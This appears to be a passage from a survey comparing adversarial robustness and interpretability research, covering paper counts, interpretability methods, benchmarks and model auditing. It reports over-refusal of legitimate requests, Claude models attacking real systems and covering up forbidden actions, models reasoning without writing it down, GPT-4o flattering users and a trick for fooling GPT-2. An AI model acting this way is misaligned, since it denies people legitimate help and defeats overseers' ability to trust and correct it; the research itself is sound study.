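Language models have also become more resistant to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who can keep trying may still get through. OpenAI also uses classifiers and later checks for misuse.

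Refusing harmful requests more reliably can make a model less useful for legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic found the opposite problem in Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

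## Counting the papers and people in the two fields

Adversarial robustness and interpretability have no agreed boundaries, so which field is larger can depend on which papers someone counts. For example, a count of interpretability papers may or may not include one that explains a hospital's risk scores, and the same is true of jailbreak papers in a count of robustness research. A count is therefore useful only if it comes with the rule used to choose the papers.

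### Papers grouped by citation

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, applied the same procedure to both fields. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that groups scientific papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another. They proceeded as follows:

1. Find clusters in which at least 5% of papers contain a keyword such as "adversarial example" or "interpretability" and at least half are about AI. This gave 42 clusters, including some on a third subject, reward learning.
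2. Read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and keep those that seem to be about safety. This left 13.
3. Read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each, estimate the share of relevant papers, and drop any cluster below 40%.

Citation clusters include papers that an ordinary search would miss because they don't use the expected keywords. The last column of the table is the number of papers multiplied by the estimated share.

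| Cluster | Papers | Relevant share | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Testing and verification | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Making models interpretable | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
| Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |

The three robustness clusters hold 6,154 papers, of which about 5,640 are relevant, and the two interpretability clusters hold 5,004, of which about 4,200 are relevant. Robustness has about a third more relevant papers. Each relevant share could be wrong by ten percentage points, but if the robustness share were that much too high and the interpretability share that much too low, robustness would still lead by about 5,020 papers to 4,700.

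The lead depends more on whether borderline work is counted. Toner and Acharya dropped five clusters that contained some interpretability research, on subjects such as data visualisation and language processing, but they dropped no robustness clusters. The five clusters held roughly 530 relevant papers, and adding these reduces the lead to 19%. The count also missed robustness papers because the keywords left out "distributional shift", a common term for accidental failures on unfamiliar data.

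The clusters also date from before August 2021, so they leave out most of the work on attacking chatbots and most of the growth in mechanistic interpretability.

### Lists of papers on attacks

Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, Waseda University's announcement that it would continue the list. The Waseda researchers trained a classifier on the words in Carlini's entries and now run it on new papers on the preprint server arXiv. By 1 September 2026, they had added 2,806 papers, about 240 a month. August's total was 226, so output seems to have been steady over the year.

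The two numbers add up to about 16,500, but the classifier may not select papers by the same standard as Carlini. It accepts any paper with a score of at least 40%. In tests it ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time, but even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when most papers are unrelated. For example, wrongly accepting 0.5% of 100,000 unrelated papers would add 500 false entries.

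Some of the August entries are far from the original subject, such as a study of detecting machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and one on firewalls for web applications. The entries also cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned training data. Elimadi's paper on superposition, which belongs at least as much to interpretability as to adversarial robustness, scores 96%.

A wider definition gives a much larger number. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, tracks English-language research from many databases, and its page on adversarial machine learning covers 2019 to 2024. Authors in China contributed to 8,984 articles, or 27% of the total, and authors in the United States to 6,064, or 18%. Both figures imply a total of about 33,000, more than twice the length of Carlini's list. ETO's *Documentation* describes its totals as estimates, because statistical models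 assign articles to topics and staff decide what each topic includes.

### Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

Searches for interpretability research vary just as much. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", or for the abbreviation "XAI". They found 18,254 papers from about a decade, excluding reviews and papers not in English.

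*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022 by searching for keywords, following the citations and references of the papers it found, and removing mistakes by hand.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) used a looser search and counted 8,097 publications from 2025 in Scopus with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords. The terms don't have to be close together, so a medical study that uses an interpretable model to predict infections would count, even if it contributes nothing to interpretability methods. Replacing "interpretable" with "interpretability" gives 7,767, but many papers must contain both words, so the two totals can't be added.

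Mechanistic interpretability is far smaller by this kind of count. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched another database, Web of Science, for exact phrases.

| Phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The bottom row is certainly too low. A single workshop on mechanistic interpretability received 143 submissions in 2024, more than six times as many as the papers in the database for that year, although some were rejected or never reached a journal. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases do not cover. Other researchers do similar work without using the term "mechanistic interpretability". Probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect what information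 a network's activations contain, is older than the term but is now often counted as part of the field.

Broader searches instead include unrelated papers, because biologists and doctors also look for mechanistic explanations. Most of the results from PubMed, a medical database, were about medicine, including a study that combined machine learning with models of brain tumours.

### Safety papers at three conferences

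A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each of those one main subject.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
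| Red-teaming (searching for ways to make a model misbehave) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |

Interpretability has more than twice as many papers as adversarial robustness in this table. But much red-teaming research is about jailbreaks, and many safeguards are meant to stop them. Counting red-teaming and safeguards as robustness brings its total to 783 papers, 19% more than interpretability. That total may be too high, since red-teamers also look for failures that involve no attacker. Some monitoring methods read models' activations, so some of the 53 monitoring papers could count as interpretability, but even all of them would raise its total only to 710.

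Adversarial robustness, narrowly defined, was the largest subject among safety papers at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, although they accepted only 105 safety papers in total in those years. Interpretability overtook it in 2023.

These totals are small because the count defines safety narrowly, as work on the most advanced AI systems and on models that pursue the wrong aims. Papers on reliability, explainable AI and truthfulness went into a separate class. That class would probably include a new way to train CIFAR-10 classifiers, or a method that highlights the parts of a scan behind a diagnosis. The count therefore leaves out much of the older work in both fields and can't show which is larger overall. It also leaves out blog posts and workshop papers, an omission that matters more for mechanistic interpretability.

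ETO uses a much wider definition of safety. The country shares on its AI safety page imply about 56,000 articles between 2019 and 2024, by the same calculation as for adversarial machine learning.

### Growth

AI research has grown so fast that a rising number of papers on a subject doesn't show that its share of the field is rising. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, growth of about 26% a year. One of the five conferences did not take place in 2014, so the true rate was slightly lower.

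The number of explainable AI papers in Web of Science grew faster than that, more than doubling between 2022 and 2024. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

ETO found that annual output in adversarial machine learning rose by 105% in China and 395% in India between 2019 and 2024, but fell by 9% in the United States. US output on safety as a whole, by ETO's wide definition, rose by 66% over the same period, however. The figures for China need some caution because ETO covers only articles with an English title or abstract.

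Toner and Acharya had already found that the United States led in both fields, while other regions differed between them. Chinese output was growing quickly in robustness but lagged much further behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that European data-protection law may have encouraged research on explanations because it seemed to give people a right to have automated decisions explained.

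### The mechanistic interpretability workshop

Mechanistic interpretability has grown fastest of all. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Submissions grew to 5.6 times their 2024 number in two years, whereas growth of 26% a year would have brought them to only 1.6 times that number.

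Some of this growth comes from papers that AI tools made easy to produce. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions to 24%, or from about 13 to about 190, and one person was first author of six papers in 2026. Submissions with more than one author rose from about 130 to about 610, so most of the growth has another source, although teams can also submit AI-written papers.

Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop's programme, ran every submission through Pangram, which detects AI-written text by dividing a paper into passages and scoring each one. AI-written text became more common with each workshop, and single-author papers contained more of it than average. It was rarest in the best papers. In more than 90% of the spotlight papers, Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the passages. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because the abstract made no sense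 or some of the references were obviously made up.

The detector classifies papers only by their writing style, so it may flag sound work by someone who used AI to improve their English and miss a paper reporting experiments that an AI agent ran.

Acceptance is also becoming a weaker sign of quality, because reviewers use the same AI tools. In 2026 the detector flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and every passage in 17%. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that received both human-written and AI-written reviews, scores were on average 1.38 points higher in the AI-written reviews. Heavily AI-written papers may also be inflating counts of adversarial research, but nobody has published the same analysis for the Waseda list.

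### Attack papers and defence papers

More adversarial papers present attacks than defences. Zhang, who thinks reviewers hold attacks to a lower standard, sorted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy by their main contribution. After removing duplicates and excluding benchmarks, surveys and papers with no clear main contribution, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

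Attack papers outnumber defence papers by more in security venues than in AI venues. Security conferences and journals had published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, while AI conferences and journals had published 332 and 297. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML had published slightly more defence papers than attack papers, but CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, had published 4.6 attack papers for every defence paper.

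The ratio of attack to defence papers also depends on which surveys are counted. A survey of black-box attacks cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while surveys of certified robustness and jailbreak filters cited more defence papers than attack papers. Several of the surveys were about privacy, so the overall ratio is only a rough guide to research on adversarial examples.

Zhang reports an average ratio of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper for a separate group of surveys. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites five attack papers for every defence paper and another cites one for every five, the average is (5 + 0.2)/2 = 2.6, although the two surveys balance out. Zhang's figures imply totals of about 878 attack papers and 557 defence papers in this group, a ratio of about 1.6.

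Attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since about 2016, with the largest gap in 2021. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but probably only because the surveys were written too early to cite much recent work.

### Researchers and staff

Estimates of how many people work in the two fields are much rougher. According to one from 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, in 67 active organisations. It is based on staff pages, professional profiles and published work, with a personal guess for each organisation. Interpretability is one of the three largest categories, but adversarial robustness is part of a miscellaneous category, so the estimate can't show which field has more people.

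The estimated growth of 21% a year is also doubtful, because the calculation uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since it was founded. A group that started with one person in 2015 and has 30 today would be counted as 30 people in both years. This makes the early totals too high and the estimated growth too low.

Many authors work outside these organisations. Of 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Adversarial research is probably spread even more widely. According to ETO, the field's most productive institution between 2019 and 2024 was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 545 articles, and the most productive company was Microsoft, with 140.

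### Which field is larger

| What the count covers | Adversarial robustness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers in citation clusters, to 2021 | 5,640 | 4,200 |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 298 | 657 |
| The same, with red-teaming and safeguards added to robustness | 783 | 657 |
| Broad searches | About 33,000 (2019–2024) | 18,254 (about a decade) |
| Narrower searches | 13,697 on adversarial examples (to September 2025) | 23 that use the term "mechanistic interpretability" (2024 only) |

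Only the counts in the first three rows use the same method for both fields. In those rows the fields are similar in size, with robustness larger in two and interpretability larger in one. The broad searches used different databases, years and definitions, so they show only that each field has well over 10,000 papers.

Mechanistic interpretability alone is probably still much smaller than adversarial robustness. Its workshop received 801 submissions in 2026, including rejected papers, while the Waseda list gained 2,806 papers in a little under a year. But the workshop's submissions more than doubled with each edition, so the difference may not last long.

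## How interpretability research works and checks its results

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to find out how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A person could list the names, cross out any that appears twice and give the remaining one. The model might do the same, or use another method that happens to work.

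Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes a name about 35 times as likely as the other. Here is what each of the main interpretability methods needs and what it could show about this example.

| Method | Input | Output for the example |
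|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The sentence and the model's gradients | A score for each word's effect on the answer |
| Probe | Activations from many sentences, with labels | Whether a layer contains, say, the position of the repeated name |
| Activation patching | The sentence and a version with other names | The parts of the model that the answer depends on |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large amount of text | A list of active features, perhaps including "repeated name" |
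| Attribution graph | The sentence and a set of features or neurons | A diagram of how some features activate others and lead to "Mary" |

### Saliency maps and probes

A saliency map uses the same kind of gradient as an attack on an image, but leaves the input unchanged. In the example, a program computes how fast the lead of "Mary" over "John" would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. For a photograph, it computes how fast the model's output would change with each pixel and displays the results as a picture.

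A plain gradient misses effects that have levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the reason for the high score. A method called integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along the way from a baseline b, such as a black image:

attribution = (x − b) × average gradient between b and x

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The map still shows only which inputs matter, not what the model does with them.

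To build a probe for the example, a researcher collects GPT-2's activations at the last word of many sentences and labels each sentence by whether the repeated name came first or second. If a logistic model trained on some of the sentences predicts the label well on the others, the activations contain that information. However, a probe can't show whether GPT-2 uses it.

### Activation patching and circuits

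To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activations and see whether the answer changes. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from some words to others. Wang and colleagues tested them as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the lead of "Mary" over "John".
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names.
3. Run the original again, but replace one head's output with its output from step 2.
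4. Measure how much the lead changes.

They used a refinement called path patching, which changes only what a head sends directly to one chosen destination. This let them work backwards from the answer. They first found the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The result is a circuit, meaning a set of components that together do the task. It has 26 heads, and most of the work goes like this:

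- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
- Others pass this to the last word and steer later heads away from both mentions of "John".
- "Name mover" heads then look mostly at "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Further tests supported these roles. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that GPT-2 steers the name movers using both the repeated name and its position, and that the position matters more.

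Wang and colleagues also found that disabling all the name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, because other heads then performed the same function.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A circuit of heads says little about what the activations mean. If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, as the superposition account holds, reading its numbers one at a time will not help. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It turns a list of activations, a, into a longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

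f = ReLU(V·a + c) and â = W·f + b

Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The second term penalises active features. At λ = 1, ten features with a total activation of 20 and an error of 5 give a loss of 25, while forty features with a total activation of 30 and no error give a loss of 30, so training pushes towards using the ten. People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

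*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used sparse features to study when GPT-2 small fails at the Mary and John task. The model got 79.7% of the sentences right, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. The score is probably lower because the right name had to be the model's first choice, not just likelier than the other name.

An attribution graph, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, connects features into an explanation of one answer. A program estimates how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

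contribution = activation of the earlier feature × its effect per unit on the later one

It then removes the weak connections. The original version treated each head's attention to different words as fixed. That is a serious omission for the example, because GPT-2's choice between "Mary" and "John" depends mainly on which name the name movers attend to. The graph could show "Mary" passing to the output but not why the heads had attended to it.

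Researchers can also trace circuits through a model's own neurons instead of autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that the resulting explanations were equally sparse.

### Randomising the model

An explanation can look convincing even when it is unrelated to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. A saliency map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot in both tests.

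Plain gradients passed the test. So did GradCAM, which uses the gradient of a class's score at the last convolutional layer to mark the image regions that most affect that score. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

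After several of the network's layers were randomised, a person could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the black background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there and even a random network gives a map shaped like the digit.

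These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed the checks. A method that ignores the model is still useless for debugging it, but passing doesn't show that a map is right. For most photographs, nobody knows what the correct map would be.

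### Attacking the explanation

Explanations can also have adversarial examples. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) describes imperceptible changes to an image that don't change the predicted label but make the saliency map highlight parts of the image that a person would consider irrelevant. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), this worked on simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

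This attack moves an image alongside the decision boundary, rather than across it as an ordinary attack does. Suppose a model's score is x₁² + x₂². At the point (1, 0), the score is 1 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the map attributes the score entirely to x₁. At (0, 1), the score is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 2), so the map attributes the score entirely to x₂. An image has thousands of dimensions, so a far smaller change can have a similar effect.

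Random noise can be enough to change the explanations some methods give. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added noise to handwritten digits and found that the classifier's confidence barely changed, while some explanations changed dramatically. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on variations of the input, was among the worst affected.

A gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so both maps may be correct for their own inputs. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* therefore rejects the conclusion that such methods are broken. The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a map as a general reason for a decision, for example to justify a diagnosis, because an almost identical scan could produce a different reason.

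### Checking the Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original lead. However, a circuit can do well on this test and still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model has two separate ways to get the right answer, a circuit that includes only one of them will still produce the right output.

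They therefore compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The results stayed close when they chose heads at random or by type. When they searched for the most damaging set, the difference reached 3.09, almost as large as the original lead. As with images, a search found failures that random tests had missed. A smaller circuit without the spare heads came even closer to the full model's normal lead, within 0.1, but was clearly less complete.

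The circuit helped the researchers fool the model. GPT-2 finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, so they repeated the other name too, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers admitted that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

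### The worst case for three circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested the Mary and John circuit and two others on their worst inputs. For each task they combined 1,000 normal inputs with 1,000 altered ones. They ran the circuit on the normal input while the rest of the model received signals from the altered one. Then they measured how far the circuit's predictions, q, were from the full model's, p, over all possible next words w:

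divergence = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that is not repeated | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Give a year later than the starting year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Identical predictions would give a divergence of zero. A divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the words the model predicts about 1/170 of the probability the model gives them. So the circuit also did badly on average, despite keeping 87% of the lead in the original test. The two results are compatible because the lead compares only two names, and a circuit can favour "Mary" over "John" by the right margin while giving both too little probability. The new test was also harsher, since the altered sentence could involve a different place and object.

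Many of the worst failures on the name task involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in such sentences. The dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit may have other gaps.

The year circuit did best of the three. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. But these were the worst cases in a random sample, and a deliberate search could find worse ones for all three circuits.

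### Benchmarks

Researchers wanted common tests for the many methods in use. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and whether they help to remove knowledge from a model. It showed that autoencoders that rebuilt activations more accurately often did not perform better in practice.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from the same year, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the repeated name. In the second track, a method that trains on examples of the variable did best, and autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

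Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can make artificial data whose features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on such data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than this artificial data, but a good reconstruction is still weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

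Benchmarks that ask AI interpretability agents to rediscover a published circuit have another problem, which is that an agent can pass without investigating anything if it already knows the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes answers in which Claude recites the main parts of the Mary and John circuit and names the paper that described it.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

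If autoencoders find a model's real concepts, those concepts should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. For the autoencoder version, they trained a probe on only the features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, usually 16 or 128 of them.

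A researcher could try many autoencoders and report whichever did best on the test data, which would make the method look better than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using validation data to choose the best of a set of methods for each question, then recording its score on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes in the set and once without.

With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 questions, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a probe does better in validation than on the test. If a plain probe scores 0.90 on both and an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 in validation but 0.88 on the test, choosing the autoencoder probe lowers the test score by 0.02.

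The researchers had expected autoencoders to do better when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. On average, the autoencoders did not help in any of these cases. Their readable features did reveal some flaws in the datasets, but simpler methods found the same flaws.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those used for training, autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

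In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls this reaction an overcorrection. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders may be worse for acting on concepts people already know but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This is a fair reply to the probe experiments, because a probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect. But it does not answer Korznikov and colleagues, whose test was about discovery.

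### Back to individual neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to make no sense. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most such confusion comes from poor tools and flaws in older networks, not from superposition. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

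The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots, and warns against relying on the exact number.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues gave firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though this was fairly easy because the passages that didn't activate it were random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's real activations with predicted ones, which repaired 73% of the damage done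 by switching the neuron off.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Allowing the same rise in loss, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Both sides can be right. Even if people can read almost every neuron, a full explanation of one word may involve far too many of them to follow.

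*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, looks at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron that promotes the word "John" in contexts with little in common, such as the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not rule out a neuron that adds different concepts on different occasions.

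*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen without training detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### Auditing models

An auditor looks for unwanted behaviour in a model before or after release. To test auditing methods, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. In one such test, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the model's last stage of training, which helped to reveal hidden behaviours. They also found that most methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

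Researchers can test a finding about a released model by changing the activations they think matter and seeing whether the behaviour changes, even though they have no list of planted faults to check against. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a new technique to read the concepts a model is ready to put into words. By measuring and changing these concepts, they found reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. They also applied the technique to auditing.

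Anthropic has since made such work a priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim at a complete understanding of models but now concentrates on research that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so investigators may miss more if they rely on its written reasoning.

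### The sceptics and Potts's reply

Sceptics doubt that interpretability research will produce useful results. Some think the best models will always be the hardest to interpret, or that a faithful explanation of a complex system must be too complex to use. Others regard AI as engineering, in which results matter more than understanding. They point out that interpretability seems to have contributed little to the great advances in AI, and that simple methods with more computing power have repeatedly outperformed designs based on human insight.

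In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts adds that engineers need theories, as structural engineers need models of wind. The paper lists improvements that came from studying networks' insides, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better vision transformers. Studying how language models represent word order also helped them handle much longer texts, and that method complements increases in computing power.

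The comparison with biology is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short enough to use. Potts's list of improvements is stronger evidence, although it relies on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal studies of how networks behave, which a sceptic might call ordinary engineering.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no one used a circuit or a feature to find the cause. Potts could cite no safety success from interpretability. If responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on massive adversarial testing, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. Lindsey's account of models that reason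 without writing their reasoning down suggests that this may happen soon.

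## Comparing the maturity of the two fields

Potts trusts adversarial testing more than interpretability for judging a model's risks, which suggests that robustness research is more mature. But a field can have good tests and still be far from solving its problem. The table lists seven signs of maturity that readers can check separately.

| Sign of maturity | What to check |
|---|---|
| An agreed problem | Whether different groups define success in the same way |
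| A shared measure | Whether they would give the same system about the same score |
| Benchmarks that track progress | Whether a public record shows newer methods doing better |
| Refutation of weak results | Whether researchers re-test published claims and accept the outcome |
| Theory with guarantees | Whether proofs cover systems that people use |
| Use in practice | Whether developers and other firms rely on the methods |
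| A place in standards and law | Whether rules require the work and standards explain how to do it |

### Problem and measure

For small changes to images, robustness researchers agree on defining the problem by the worst-case loss and measuring success by robust accuracy at a stated budget. Two groups that run AutoAttack on the same network with the same images and budget should get almost the same robust accuracy.

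For language models, however, researchers still disagree about which texts count as attacks, and an attack's measured success rate depends on which judge scores the model's answers.

Interpretability researchers have no definition of a good explanation that covers all their methods. They use saliency maps, probes and circuits to answer different questions, and two tests of the same circuit can give opposite impressions, as they did for the Mary and John circuit. Researchers haven't agreed on how much of a model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce.

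### Benchmarks and refutation

RobustBench shows the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rising from 44.04% in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024. The closest equivalents in interpretability, SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, date only from 2025, so they can't yet show a long trend.

Researchers in both fields re-test published results, but robustness researchers have done so for longer. The outcome of their re-tests is usually beyond dispute, because anyone can check an adversarial image by measuring how much it was changed and running the classifier on it. When Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen defences, the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

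Interpretability researchers have published critical tests of their own methods since at least 2018. Google DeepMind's team reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and then changed its priorities, which is good scientific practice. But these tests are less conclusive than those in adversarial robustness. For example, guided backpropagation failed the checks of Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 but passed similar checks on different images in 2021. Suh, Hurley and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of explainable AI papers tested explanations on the people they were meant for.

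### Theory with guarantees

Robustness research has proofs that no attack exists within a given bound, while interpretability has few comparable guarantees. One exception is integrated gradients, whose attributions always add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. This guarantees the total, but not that the method has divided it correctly among the input's features.

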